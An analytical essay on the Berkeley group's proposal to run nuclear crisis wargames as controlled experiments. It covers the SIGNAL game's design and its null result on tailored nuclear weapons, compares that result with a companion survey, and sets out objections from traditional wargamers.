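# Wargames as controlled experiments: the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab's method and the "Next-generation wargames" argument

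## Why the Berkeley group proposed running wargames as experiments

A wargame is a simulated conflict in which people make decisions and face their consequences. The players may talk around a table, push counters across a map or log on to a website. The US Department of Defense uses wargames widely to inform its decisions, as the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, noted in *Defense Analysis* (2023).

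In *A (Very) Brief Introduction to (War)Gaming* (2024), Andrew Reddie, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, traces modern wargaming to Prussia, where the officer Georg von Reisswitz designed a map game called Kriegsspiel and used data from the Napoleonic wars to model what each unit could do. The US Naval War College took up wargaming in 1886. Games about political decisions began during the Cold War, when the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the US military, and the economist Thomas Schelling used them to think through limited wars that might turn nuclear.

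The seminar wargame is a common type for questions of strategy. A small group of officials or experts plays it mainly through discussion, usually once. Lakkaraju, Reinhardt and colleagues (2020) describe how it runs in *Experimental Wargames to Address the Complexity—Scarcity Gap*. Each team represents a state. The organizers hand out a scenario, and the teams say what they would do, in their own words and with few limits. A group outside the teams, called the white cell, then decides what those moves lead to, which is known as adjudication. If one team sends warships through a strait, the white cell rules on whether they get through and what the other side sees. The white cell also adds events that suit the purpose of the game, and the next round starts from the resulting situation.

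People run wargames for different reasons, and much of the Berkeley argument depends on distinguishing them. In an essay for the national security outlet Lawfare, *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming* (2023), Reddie and the nuclear engineer Bethany Goldblum, also at Berkeley, separate teaching, exploration and analysis. A teaching game makes an idea such as deterrence vivid to students or officers. An exploratory game helps experts find out what a problem involves, such as what information a minister would want before deciding. An analytical game collects data to answer a specific question. Problems arise when someone treats the outcome of a teaching or exploratory game as a forecast. In a podcast interview, *Wargaming's Past, Present, and Future with Andrew Reddie* (2024), Reddie gave the example of a game that lets an incoming secretary of state rehearse the job. The game may do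 that well but give no grounds for predicting how a war with China would go.

### The project and the lab

The group's work began as the Project on Nuclear Gaming. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a philanthropic foundation, gave Berkeley $500,000 to use games to study new kinds of nuclear weapons, according to its announcement, *Eight Grants to Address Emerging Threats in Nuclear Security*. Berkeley's partners were Sandia and Lawrence Livermore, two of the US nuclear weapons laboratories. Reddie (2019), in *Experimental Gaming*, dates the announcement to September 2017 and writes that Sandia contributed game technology and systems analysis, while Livermore contributed knowledge of weapons effects and hosted workshops. Michael Nacht, a Berkeley professor and former assistant secretary of defense, was a principal investigator, according to Vu (2019), in *Bringing out the science of wargames*.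 Reddie was then a doctoral candidate. The project's main product was SIGNAL, a three-player nuclear crisis game with board and online versions.

Reddie later founded the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab with $1.86 million in seed money from Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, and Nacht became one of its faculty directors. In its profile of the new lab, *Berkeley Risk and Security Lab*, Founders Pledge listed the nuclear gaming project as earlier work by people affiliated with the lab, so the lab inherited the method. Its work extends beyond wargames to the dangers of new military technology in general, including AI in nuclear command.

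### The argument

In December 2018 Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues published *Next-generation wargames* in *Science*. They proposed combining games with the experimental methods of the social sciences to create "human-derived, large-n datasets for replicable, quantitative analysis", where n is the number of observations. They thought the time was right because cheap game-building software and cloud computing now let researchers run large multiplayer games. Over the next five years the group explained its reasoning more fully, mostly by describing the weaknesses it saw in each alternative.

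History offers little evidence about nuclear crises. Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL*, cite a standard dataset of 482 international crises between 1918 and 2016, but few of them were nuclear, and those differ from one another in many ways at once. Past crises also cannot show the effect of a weapon that nobody has yet fielded. Goldblum, Reddie and Reinhardt (2019) wrote in *Wargames as experiments* that the Peloponnesian War could teach "probably not much" about a conflict that is both cyber and nuclear.

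Formal models don't need historical data, since the analyst writes down what each side wants and knows and then derives what it will do. The conclusions therefore depend on the assumptions. Many models assume that leaders are rational or perfectly informed, and Reddie, Booth and colleagues (2023) warn in *Wargames as Data* that the results can be "perfect, but perfectly inhuman". Much of the nuclear literature studies two players who meet once, and adding a third player or letting the players hide information can make a solution intractable to compute. Computer simulations can handle more detail, but someone still has to supply the rules of behavior, often from interviews with a handful of experts.

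The situations that matter are too complex to model from first principles, and the historical data are too scarce to correct the models. Lakkaraju and colleagues call this the "complexity-scarcity gap." It leaves analysts with models that are too simple or that mainly reflect their own assumptions. The group proposed having people generate the missing data by playing wargames. Researchers could then use the records to build new models or check old ones.

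Survey experiments already do something like this. Researchers describe a crisis to hundreds of respondents, vary one detail at random, and compare the answers. Reddie, Booth and colleagues grant that this captures real human judgment at scale. But respondents face no live opponent and no consequences for a reckless answer, and they tend to answer in line with their ideals. In a wargame, by contrast, threats come from another player who may carry them out.

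Traditional wargames do have a live opponent and consequences, but Goldblum and Reddie object that organizers usually run each game only once, so there is nothing to compare it with. Pooling different games doesn't help much. As Reddie told SIGNAL Magazine (which is unrelated to the SIGNAL game) in *Researchers Add Data Science to Art of Wargames*, one game about Vietnam and another about Korea don't add up to a sample. The white cell's rulings also shape the outcome along with the players' choices, and a second white cell might rule differently. In the worst case, the white cell steers the game toward a result that suits the sponsor. Records are often incomplete too, because note-takers can't catch everything and sponsors keep the results to themselves.

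Letchford and colleagues acknowledge that scholars have found interesting trends by reading across decades of seminar games. But they object that the games almost never shared a scenario and starting conditions, so there is no valid way to test whether any difference was more than chance. The worry about sponsors also applies to the Berkeley group, because the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the US weapons laboratories, sponsored part of its work. The group's fixed, published rules give outsiders some way to check for bias.

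Finally, running SIGNAL online took less time and work than running it as a board game. A board session took four hours, and the players filled in data sheets by hand. The online version took one hour, and the software logged every move and chat message.

### What makes a wargame an experiment

An experimental wargame is one that researchers repeat under fixed rules, assigning players at random to versions that differ in one chosen factor. The treatment version contains that factor and the control version lacks it. Letchford and colleagues ask for five properties:

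- Randomization: chance decides who plays which version, so that hawks or experts don't gather in one of them.
- Replicability: different people can play the same game from the same starting conditions, often enough to build up a usable sample.
- Controllability: the researchers can change one thing at a time and leave the rest alone.
- Instrumentation: the game records what players do, with as little human interpretation afterwards as possible.
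- Neutrality: neither the rules nor the researchers nudge players toward the result that the hypothesis predicts.

SIGNAL has no white cell, the group of experts who judge moves in other wargames, because the game was meant to be replicable and neutral. Written rules settle every move instead, though they represent the world more crudely than experts could.

The group's 2020 list included "sufficient realism", which randomization has since replaced. Realism still matters to Reddie, Booth and colleagues, who treat it as one corner of a "trilemma" in which a designer trades it off against analytical usefulness and player engagement. A realistic game has so many variables that nobody can tell which of them caused the outcome. Simplifying the game isolates the cause but may bore players into making careless choices.

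### An example: AI advice in nuclear command

Goldblum and Reddie illustrate the need for control games by asking whether adding AI decision-support software to a state's nuclear command-and-control system would make escalation more likely.

Suppose a group of former officials plays one crisis with such software available, and the game ends in a nuclear strike. That game can't show whether the software caused the strike, because nobody knows what the same people would have done without it. The group may have been aggressive, the scenario may have made war likely, or the white cell may have ruled harshly on an early move. If a game like this has a three in ten chance of ending in a strike without the software, it has the same chance with software that makes no difference.

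Control games supply that base rate. The researchers prepare two versions of the crisis, identical except for the software, assign players by chance and run each version many times. Say that 12 of 20 treatment games end in a strike, against 6 of 20 control games (the numbers are invented). The estimated effect is 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30, or 30 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would bounce around from one batch of games to the next, is

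√(0.6 × 0.4 / 20 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 20) = 0.15

An approximate 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 1 to 59 points, so the software might have almost no effect or a very large one. If each version were played 200 times with the same proportions, the interval would narrow to roughly 21 to 39 points.

This is why the argument relies so heavily on games being cheap to repeat. The sample is also smaller than the number of players, because the three players in a game react to one another and so are not independent observations. Reddie told SIGNAL Magazine that the project's unit of analysis was the game, not the player.

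Even a clean difference would not show which feature of the software mattered. If the software also gave the treatment players better intelligence, the extra information could have caused the strikes. Testing that would take a third version, with the same information on paper and no software. The Berkeley group had this kind of extension in mind early on. In *Researchers want you to play this game to understand the risks of nuclear conflict* (2019), an article that the World Economic Forum carried, Reddie named AI decision support as something the same framework could test.

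### From the game to the crisis

The argument also needs the premise that people's behavior in a game is some evidence of how they would behave in a crisis. Without that premise, the results apply only to games, no matter how many are run or how well they are controlled.

Lakkaraju and colleagues answer that the aim is to detect a change in behavior when the conditions change, not to predict what leaders will do. For that purpose, they argue, players need not act as they would in real life. This is right about internal validity, the extent to which a study shows that the factor it varied caused the difference it measured. But it does not establish external validity, the extent to which the result holds outside the study, in this case in real crises with real leaders. A policymaker who cites the result assumes that behavior in a real crisis would at least change in the same direction.

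Random assignment might not correct for players who behave unrealistically because they are in a game. Letchford and colleagues saw some players fire nuclear weapons at random. If that happens equally in both versions, it mostly adds noise to the comparison. Players who try a new weapon because it is new and nobody will die are a worse problem. That motive exists only in the treatment version, so it would look like an effect of the weapon, and random assignment would not remove it.

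Reddie's 2019 slides cite research linking virtual worlds with real ones, including studies of personality and infectious disease in World of Warcraft and of prices in EverQuest II. These studies make it harder to dismiss games as mere play, but they examine situations very different from a president deciding whether to launch. Lakkaraju and colleagues say that whether ordinary players behave like officials is an empirical question that researchers should test. That seems fair, though it means the premise was a hypothesis when the project began.

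### What the group promised

In May 2019, Reddie told Vu that other teams had data from a handful of plays, whereas "we can collect data from thousands of games". *Calling Gamers*, in Sandia's own newspaper, also referred to thousands of playthroughs. The first round of data collection closed that December with only 479 usable games, 447 of them online. The game's builders still knew of no larger academic wargame dataset.

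The group was more modest about how its method compares with others. Reddie told Vu that its games could "complement traditional wargaming", and Letchford and colleagues say that SIGNAL lacks the battlefield realism of a tactical game and the contact with policymakers that a seminar provides. Lakkaraju and Reddie (2019), in *Experimental wargaming and quantitative analysis*, planned to benchmark it against both a seminar version and a survey. But Goldblum and Reddie say that a single seminar game cannot support analytical conclusions. That would limit traditional wargames to teaching and exploration, and many traditional wargamers think their games do more.

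## What the SIGNAL nuclear game and its companion survey found

The Berkeley group first tried its method on a question about tailored nuclear weapons, meaning those with special effects. SIGNAL has two, a precise low-yield weapon and one whose electromagnetic pulse (EMP) disables infrastructure. The question was topical because the US government announced plans for a new low-yield warhead in 2018.

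*Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) sets out the debate over tailored nuclear weapons. Supporters argue that a threat to use a very destructive weapon in a regional conflict isn't credible, so a state with smaller weapons deters its enemies better. Critics answer that leaders may find it easier to use a weapon that kills fewer civilians. They also worry that a state that sees a missile coming can't tell whether the warhead is small or large, and may respond as if it were large. Tailored weapons may also make no difference.

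### How a game runs

Three players log on to SIGNAL through a web browser, watch a short video and complete a tutorial. Each leads an invented country, Green, Purple or Orange, on a map of hexagons. Green and Purple have nuclear weapons. Orange has none, but gets extra resources and a bonus point in the final score. Small grey states hold some of the food, oil, iron and precious metals that all three players want. In the *SIGNAL Game Manual* (Armenta, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2020), each player starts with 25 coins and a deck of cards for building towns and bases, defending territory, and attacking with infantry, ships, missiles or cyber weapons.

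The game has five rounds, each with a signaling, an action and an upkeep phase. Suppose Purple controls the food in a grey state and Green wants it. In the signaling phase, Green puts one token on the food hex and two on hexes inside Purple. Players can act only where they have placed tokens, so each token is a possible threat. It may also be a bluff, since a player can place twelve tokens but only eight cards. Green then lays two cards face down, at a cost of one coin each. Purple can see from the backs that one card is conventional and the other nuclear, but not which nuclear weapon it is or where Green might use it. The players can bargain by public or private chat, but they don't have to keep their promises.

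In the action phase, the players take turns in random order, each time pairing one card with one token. If Green sends infantry to the food hex, the attack has a 92% chance of success, or 42% if Purple has defended the hex. Nuclear attacks always succeed. A high-yield weapon destroys three hexes for the rest of the game and a low-yield weapon destroys one. (Reddie and Goldblum say the high-yield weapon destroys six, perhaps confusing the number with the six blast patterns in the manual.) An EMP weapon disables infrastructure in the target hex and its neighbors until the round ends. In the upkeep phase, players collect income and remove any population they can no longer feed.

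At the end, the game ranks the players on three goals: losing the least territory, holding the most resources and building the most infrastructure. The best player on each goal gets two points, the next gets one and the last gets none. Because only rank counts, a player can gain as much by destroying a rival's territory as by building.

### Choices made for the experiment

The designers invented the geography so that players would respond to the situation rather than act out their idea of a real country. Reddie and colleagues found that players still treated a large country at the top of the map as Russia and the region to its west as Europe, even though the map didn't label them that way. The team redrew the map and avoided the color red.

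Without a white cell, the rules had to cover every move and still be simple enough to learn quickly. For example, building a city takes no longer than firing a missile. Only one player acts at a time, which makes it easier to trace cause and effect.

The rules also contain no special penalty for nuclear use. A nuclear card costs about as much to play as other military cards, and Letchford and colleagues feared that a higher price would discourage the behavior they wanted to measure. They left players to deter one another. Some players asked for no-first-use agreements or for a nuclear-armed player's protection.

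A real leader who orders a nuclear strike has to reckon with dead civilians, fallout and the reaction of the rest of the world. Leaving these out of the game means players lose little by using nuclear weapons. It also removes most of the reason to prefer a small weapon, so the game barely tests the argument that leaders would find a less deadly weapon easier to use. The game is a better test of the worry about misreading an attack, because a face-down nuclear card could be of any type.

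The designers gave players a conventional alternative to each nuclear weapon so that nobody would feel forced to use nuclear weapons. A cyber attack works much like an EMP weapon. A conventional missile destroys the infrastructure on one hex, but only nuclear weapons destroy the hex itself.

The treatment may have changed the size of the nuclear arsenal as well as the types of weapon in it. The manual's usual nuclear deck has four high-yield cards, two low-yield cards and two EMP cards. If the treatment players received all eight, they had twice as many nuclear cards as the control players.

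### The 425 games

Reddie and Goldblum analyzed 425 online games. Green and Purple had only high-yield weapons in the 209 control games, and had tailored weapons as well in the 216 treatment games. The players came from a convenience sample (people who were easy to reach), a Berkeley laboratory's subject pool, and Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks.

Finding three people to play at once was difficult. Whetzel, Fabian and Lakkaraju (2021) report in *Experiences with SIGNAL* that most recorded sessions came from paid participants, although about a third of the players were unpaid members of the public. Project team members sometimes logged on to complete a group, and the software could replace someone who dropped out with a computer player. Letchford and colleagues removed games with team members or computer players from the project's first dataset. Reddie and Goldblum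 kept only games that lasted at least three full rounds and in which all three players stayed to the end.

Dropping unfinished games could bias the results, because players might quit after a nuclear attack, and tailored weapons might change how often that happens. But the two groups ended up almost equal in size, so there is no sign of a large imbalance.

The main analysis asks whether anyone used a nuclear weapon during the game. It uses logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds:

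ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x

Here p is the probability of nuclear use, and x is 0 for a control game and 1 for a treatment game. Reddie and Goldblum estimated b₀ at 0.981 and b₁ at 0.021, with a standard error of 0.218 for b₁. The odds of nuclear use in a control game are therefore e^0.981 = 2.67, so the probability is 2.67 / 3.67, or 73%. In a treatment game the odds are e^1.002 = 2.72, and the probability is also about 73%, less than half a percentage point higher than in a control game.

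The 95% confidence interval for b₁ is

0.021 ± 1.96 × 0.218 = −0.41 to 0.45

Converted from logarithms, the results are consistent with tailored weapons doing anything from cutting the odds of nuclear use by a third to raising them by 57%. Starting from 73%, the probability could have fallen to as low as 64% or risen to as high as 81%. The experiment found no effect, but its results don't rule out one large enough to matter to a government.

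The table gives the main results of the game and its companion survey. The counts are derived from the published coefficients. An odds ratio of 1 means tailored weapons made no difference.

| Outcome | Without tailored weapons | With tailored weapons | Odds ratio, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game: any nuclear use | 152 of 209 (73%) | 158 of 216 (73%) | 0.67 to 1.57 |
| Game: nuclear use before the last round | 127 of 209 (61%) | 142 of 216 (66%) | 0.83 to 1.84 |
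| Game: high-yield use | 149 of 209 (71%) | 149 of 216 (69%) | 0.59 to 1.36 |
| Survey: any nuclear use recommended | 34 of 104 (33%) | 67 of 104 (64%) | 2.1 to 6.6 |
| Survey: high-yield use recommended | 34 of 104 (33%) | 21 of 104 (20%) | 0.28 to 0.98 |

Players knew when the game would end, so in the last round they could use nuclear weapons without fear of retaliation. The team had chosen a fixed ending so that board games would fit into scheduled events. When Reddie and Goldblum left out the last round, the gap between the two versions grew to five points, which is still well within the range of chance. It grew because 25 control games went nuclear only in the last round, compared with 16 treatment games.

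The game gives little evidence that players substituted tailored weapons for high-yield ones. High-yield use was only two points lower in the treatment games than in the control games. Control players had only high-yield nuclear weapons, so the number of control games with high-yield use should equal the number with any nuclear use, but the coefficients imply 149 and 152. Correcting this small inconsistency would not make the difference between treatment and control games significant.

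An early analysis showed a much larger effect. In 2019 Reddie presented results from 44 games in which tailored weapons raised the estimated probability of nuclear first use from about 58% to 88%, a statistically significant increase. The slides labelled the result preliminary and for illustration only, and it did not appear in the larger dataset. Chance or the format of the games could explain the difference. The early games were probably board games, since the three board sessions that Lakkaraju and Reddie list up to April 2019 total exactly 44 games, and the students, faculty and professionals in those sessions may have played differently face to face.

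### Results by player

Reddie and Goldblum also analyzed the 850 nuclear-armed players individually and again found no significant effect. This analysis appears to repeat the comparison between games rather than provide separate evidence.

For nuclear use by individual players, the coefficients are 0.981 and 0.021, the same as in the analysis by game. The log likelihood, a measure of fit that adds up over observations, is −496.257, twice the earlier −248.129. This would happen if each game's outcome were entered twice, once for Green and once for Purple. The figures could be true individual results only if both players used nuclear weapons in every game in which either did, which is hard to believe, especially for games that went nuclear only in the last round. The smaller standard error, 0.154, therefore doesn't mean the estimate is more precise.

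The comparison of first use also adds nothing, because every game that goes nuclear has one first user. The number of first users therefore equals the number of games that went nuclear, which was 152 in the control and 158 in the treatment.

In the individual data, women had about 28% lower odds than men of being the first to use a nuclear weapon. Players who reported knowledge of nuclear issues were also less likely to go first, though that result was weaker. No background characteristic made a significant difference to nuclear use in general. High-yield use was more common in games with more players who had worked in national security, and less common in games with more players who were moderate or conservative.

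These patterns need a new test before anyone relies on them. Three of the 30 background coefficients in the five models that include all the background questions were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce one or two.

### The survey

The team had no real crises to check the game against, so they compared it with a survey experiment. Respondents advised the leader of a fictional state through three stages of a crisis: a rival planned a military base in a neighboring country, an unknown attacker launched a cyber attack, and the crisis escalated to a nuclear threat. The team randomly assigned each side's weapons. Reddie and Goldblum analyzed the answers of the 208 respondents whose situation matched one of the game's two versions.

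In the survey, tailored weapons raised the share of respondents who recommended nuclear use at some stage from 33% to 64%, and lowered the share who recommended high-yield use from 33% to 20%. Both changes were statistically significant. Older respondents recommended nuclear use less often, and conservative ones more often.

The published text gives a coefficient of 1.136 for the main effect and describes nuclear use as about three times as likely, but the table gives 1.316. The table is almost certainly right, because only its figure corresponds to whole numbers of respondents. A coefficient of 1.316 means that the odds of nuclear use were 3.7 times as high, while the probability roughly doubled.

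### Why the survey and the game disagree

Chance probably doesn't explain the difference between the two results, since the survey's confidence interval for the odds ratio lies entirely above the game's. The two methods seem to have measured different things.

One difference is the survey's list of options. Respondents could recommend any number of policies, and those with tailored weapons had three nuclear options while the others had one. Some may have included a small nuclear strike in a long list without strongly favoring it. The rankings support this reading. A nuclear strike was the first choice of 15% of respondents with tailored weapons and 9% of those without them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

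The game gave players little reason to use tailored weapons, because high-yield weapons destroyed more of a rival's territory and limiting the damage earned no points. EMP weapons made up just under 4% of all nuclear use, and Letchford and colleagues report that players made limited use of low-yield weapons too. In the early data Reddie presented, only 19 of the 124 nuclear attacks in treatment games used a tailored weapon, so making these weapons available was unlikely to change how games ended.

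Unlike survey respondents, SIGNAL players also faced consequences, though only lost points and territory. That could explain why tailored weapons mattered less in the game. But if fear of retaliation made players careful, the game should have had less nuclear use than the survey, and without tailored weapons it had more than twice as much. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, since each game gave two players up to five rounds in which to use nuclear weapons.

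*Experimental Wargaming at Sandia National Laboratories* (Reinhardt, Lakkaraju and Armenta, 2023) offers two more explanations for the game's null result. The first is that Green and Purple always had the same weapons, so neither gained an advantage from the new ones. The second is that having nuclear weapons at all, or having many, may matter more than having a particular kind. A game in which only one side had tailored weapons would test the first explanation. The design allowed for that version, but the published analysis covers only equal arsenals.

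Other features of the game may have affected the result. Letchford and colleagues saw players ignore the goals, provoke others for fun or try to arrange a three-way tie, which the scoring makes impossible. Reddie and Goldblum ask whether teams would decide differently from individuals, and whether ten players would behave differently from three. In 2024 Reddie still listed as open questions the number of players, whether to play digitally or physically, and whether to use experts or ordinary people.

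### How the team described the result

Reddie and Goldblum conclude that the game and the survey together give "limited support" to the idea that tailored weapons make nuclear use more likely. This is a fair summary, but nearly all of the support comes from the survey. They overstate the game result when they write that nuclear use "appears more likely" in the game data, because the difference there was less than half a point.

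Their Lawfare essay is more misleading. Goldblum and Reddie write that they found "some support" with the SIGNAL platform for the idea that low-yield weapons increase nuclear use and replace high-yield ones. They don't mention the survey, so readers would naturally credit the game with a finding it did not produce.

At Sandia, Reinhardt and colleagues report "no statistically significant difference" in nuclear use within SIGNAL, and Lakkaraju (2023) uses the same words in *Experimental Wargaming and Simulations*. This is the most accurate description of the game, as long as it isn't taken to mean that tailored weapons have no effect. Reinhardt and colleagues also show a preliminary analysis in which games with conflict escalated faster when players had tailored weapons. That would fit the five-point gap before the last round but can't confirm it, because both come from the same games.

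Goldblum put the effect at 2%, plus or minus 20%, in Popular Science's *How a video game could help us better understand nuclear war*, and said "we really can't say much" without more data. That margin is about one standard error, so the 95% interval is roughly twice as wide. Reddie told the magazine that the main aim had been to show that experimental wargaming was possible.

If the five-point gap is real, researchers would need about 1,500 games of each version for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. That is about seven times as many games as Reddie and Goldblum had, and in line with the thousands the team had hoped for.

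## What traditional wargamers object to, and the replies

Three months after Reddie and colleagues proposed experimental wargames in *Science*, the journal printed a critical letter, *Applying wargames to real-world policies*, from five researchers at RAND (Oberholtzer, Doll and colleagues, 2019). Reddie and his five co-authors responded in the same issue. The underlying dispute was much older. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery, 2021) describes how RAND's mathematicians and social scientists each built a political-military wargame in the 1950s. The mathematicians thought numbers could make international politics predictable, while the social scientists wanted to watch people use intuition and judgment.

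### Whether the players resemble decision-makers

Oberholtzer and colleagues questioned whether ordinary players can stand in for policy elites (current or former senior officials). Running more games doesn't solve this problem. If leaders and online volunteers respond differently to a new weapon, ten thousand games with volunteers will produce a precise, statistically significant measure of the volunteers' response that is still irrelevant to policy. PolicyEd, an educational site run by the Hoover Institution, likewise lists players with the right expertise as one quality of a good analytical game.

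Research on elites seems mixed at first. In *Would US Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), the political scientist Reid Pauly studied archived records of Cold War games and found that the US officials and officers who played them were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against opponents that had none. In *Re-assessing elite–public gaps in political behavior* (2022), the political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared existing experiments on both elites and ordinary citizens and concluded that the gaps between the two groups are smaller than his colleagues tend to assume.

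Pauly's and Kertzer's findings can both be right, because Pauly's records show how willing elites were to use nuclear weapons at all, while Kertzer's experiments show how much people change their answers when researchers change the question. SIGNAL's players used nuclear weapons in 73% of games, far from the restraint Pauly found, but a difference in expertise may not be the reason. Pauly's players also worked in teams on realistic scenarios and couldn't score points by destroying a rival's territory.

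Sandia National Laboratories (2018), a partner of the Berkeley group, had an answer in slides from June 2018, before the letter appeared. It cited research that found some similar biases in politicians and other people. It also argued that the choice of players affects the outcome of each version of a game more than it affects the difference between two versions.

That argument works if a player's background only shifts the starting point. Suppose tailored weapons raise the odds of nuclear use by half for everyone. Lay players who start at 73% would go to 80%, and officials who start at 10% would go to 14%. Both groups would become more likely to use nuclear weapons, though by different amounts. The argument fails if background also changes how people respond to the weapon. Officials might avoid a low-yield weapon because they expect the enemy to mistake it for a large one, while lay players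 see an easy way to win. An experiment on lay players would then get even the direction of the effect on officials wrong.

Reddie and Goldblum looked for signs of an elite gap in SIGNAL's data and called the differences negligible, but their data can't settle the matter. They recorded expertise as yes-or-no answers about whether players had a degree, knew about nuclear issues and had worked in national security, so a former defense secretary and a junior contractor could give identical answers. For the analysis by game, they added up the answers of all three players, including Orange, who had no nuclear weapons.

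The estimates are also imprecise. Each additional player with a national security background multiplied the odds of any nuclear use by about 1.08, with a 95% interval from 0.81 to 1.46. For high-yield weapons, each such player raised the odds of use by 40%, a statistically significant increase that is hard to call negligible. More importantly, the published models treat background and weapons as separate influences. They can show whether players with a national security background use nuclear weapons more often, but they don't test whether tailored weapons affect those players differently, which Sandia's argument depends on.

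A direct test would need many experts. If experts played half the games, the estimated gap between their response and that of lay players would have about twice the standard error of the overall effect, so detecting a gap would take about four times as many games as detecting an overall effect of the same size. A five-point gap would require roughly 12,000 games, half of them played by a total of 18,000 experts. A 30-point gap would require a few hundred games and about 500 experts. A study of realistic size could therefore detect a drastic difference between experts' and lay players' responses, but it would miss a modest one.

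Until someone runs such a study, policymakers have good reason to treat results from lay players as provisional. The objection also applies to seminar games, though less strongly, because a retired ambassador playing the president isn't actually deciding whether millions of people die.

### Whether counting outcomes misses the point

Many practitioners value wargames mainly for what they reveal about players' reasoning. Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar (2025), who work in the US Naval War College's War Gaming Department, write in *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames* that anyone who seeks quantitative rigor in a wargame has misunderstood the method. They compare this to criticizing a historian for not using regression analysis. They want to know how commanders respond when they lose a carrier or their plan fails. War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* gives officials who commission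 games a rule of thumb that a wargame isn't the best approach if the answer they want is a number.

Players' reasons matter for interpreting SIGNAL's main result, that tailored weapons made no measurable difference. The scoring may have caused this, or players may have feared retaliation, and the counts can't distinguish between the two. A government could learn something about deterrence from the result if players feared retaliation, but if the scoring caused it, the result is a product of the game's design.

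The software did capture some evidence of players' thinking. Besides the chat, it recorded when players put down tokens or cards and then withdrew them, which might show that a rival's threat had worked. But players use chat to persuade and deceive one another, so it is a poor guide to their private reasons, and asking them afterwards would help.

Reddie now makes much the same point. He and Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, write that a game's value lies partly in how and why players decide, especially if they play it only once or twice. In *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) call the discussion after the game "analytically essential". They would like to learn, for instance, which intelligence players discount and whether working in a team makes people more or less aggressive.

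To answer the question about teams, researchers would still have to count outcomes, giving the same game to teams and to individuals and comparing how often each group attacked. Players' own accounts wouldn't be enough, because the explanations people give after making a decision may be mistaken or flattering. The objection is a good one against studies that record only outcomes, but it isn't a reason to avoid experiments, since researchers can interview players after a controlled game as easily as after any other.

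### Fixed rules and human adjudicators

A white cell can deal with moves that the game's designers didn't foresee, which fixed rules don't allow. SIGNAL's handling of a nuclear attack is a good test of how much this limitation matters.

A SIGNAL player can't launch on warning, which means firing missiles before an enemy's nuclear weapon arrives. Letchford and colleagues made every action self-contained to avoid pauses in the game, so if Green fires a nuclear weapon at Purple, it goes off before Purple's next turn. Purple also learns exactly which weapon it was as soon as Green plays the card. The game therefore leaves out the minutes in which a leader knows that a missile is coming but not what it carries, and those are the minutes that worry critics of low-yield weapons. SIGNAL captures only the related danger that Purple sees a face-down nuclear card and decides to strike first.

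In a seminar game, Purple's team would announce the launch. The white cell would then decide whether Purple's radars had seen the missile, how long Purple's leader had to think and whether the order got through. One white cell might rule that Purple's missiles launched, and another that Green destroyed them on the ground, so the organizers could not compare the games.

SIGNAL's designers could close this gap by adding a card that lets a player answer an attack before it lands, but they can't write a rule for a move they haven't thought of.

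The players who tried to arrange a three-way tie wanted an outcome that the designers hadn't provided for. Letchford and colleagues list these attempts under "problematic behavior". The organizers of a seminar game might have treated them as a finding, since real governments may well prefer a stalemate to a nuclear war. Inkstick's *It's Time to Rethink Our Wargames* says that players who resist a scenario are annoying but instructive, because whatever bothers them may also bother real commanders.

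Defenders of fixed rules point out that rules leave room for invention. The European Leadership Network's *Play to Prevent* gives the example of chess, which has strict rules and allows great creativity. SIGNAL's players came up with alliances and no-first-use pledges that weren't in the rules. But chess players can only combine permitted moves in new ways, while someone in a real crisis might try a move that the game doesn't allow, such as persuading some of the opponent's forces to change sides.

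The better argument for fixed rules is that adjudicators can't be trusted to be neutral. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, writes that they often work under time pressure and in a "black box", with teaching or research goals of their own. They sometimes steer the game where they want without admitting to a "thumb on the scale". Compton and colleagues, who teach at the Naval War College as Tecott does, apply the term "black box" to computer models instead. They argue that people can question and change an officer's ruling that a carrier has survived a missile attack, but tend to accept the same answer from a computer.

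Players can challenge a ruling only if the adjudicators explain it and leave time for argument, and Tecott suggests they often don't. SIGNAL's rules are public, and the software shows players the odds before they attack. The warning that software is a black box applies better to large simulations, where programmers have buried assumptions about thousands of ships and aircraft in code. Compton and colleagues also worry that players will try to "beat the machine" instead of thinking about strategy. That concern does apply to SIGNAL, because a player could win by studying the scoring.

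The Naval War College already combines the two approaches to some extent. It has military and scientific experts agree in advance on the probable results of common engagements, such as a submarine crossing a minefield. Adjudicators look these up during the game and use their own judgment for the rest. Researchers could also give the same unusual move to several white cells. If the rulings were similar, human adjudication would be less of an obstacle to repetition than the Berkeley group fears.

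### Experience, manual games and technology

Other practitioners defend wargames as an experience. In *Why Wargaming Works* (2011), Peter Perla and Ed McGrady, two veteran wargamers, argue that playing a game is like living through a story and engages people in a way closer to real life than reading does. Marine Corps University's *Forging Wargamers* adds that players remember their pivotal decisions for life. An hour-long online game with two strangers is unlikely to have that effect, and Letchford and colleagues accept that the board version of SIGNAL was more socially immersive.

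This is a strong argument for teaching with wargames but a weaker one for trusting their conclusions, because a player who has watched a fleet sink will remember it whether the chance of that was 5% or 95%. PolicyEd notes that games are so persuasive that organizations have changed the rules to influence results and leaked results that helped their cause.

The political scientist Rex Brynen argues that manual games, played with maps and counters, are often more flexible than digital games for exploring new kinds of warfare. A designer can change a board game's rules in a few minutes, while changing a digital game's rules requires a programmer. This flexibility is most useful before an experiment starts, since changing the rules halfway through would spoil the comparison. The Berkeley group used a manual game at this stage, and Reddie and Goldblum say that the board version of SIGNAL helped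 them design the online one.

Compton and colleagues argue more broadly that adding technology doesn't by itself make a wargame more rigorous. They point to the Naval War College's games between the world wars, which officers played with model ships on the floor. Admiral Chester Nimitz later said these games had prepared the navy for everything in the war with Japan except the kamikaze attacks. This is a victorious commander's recollection, so it can't show how often the games were wrong. Nimitz also credited the many people who had played the war in many different ways, which supports repetition as much as human judgment.

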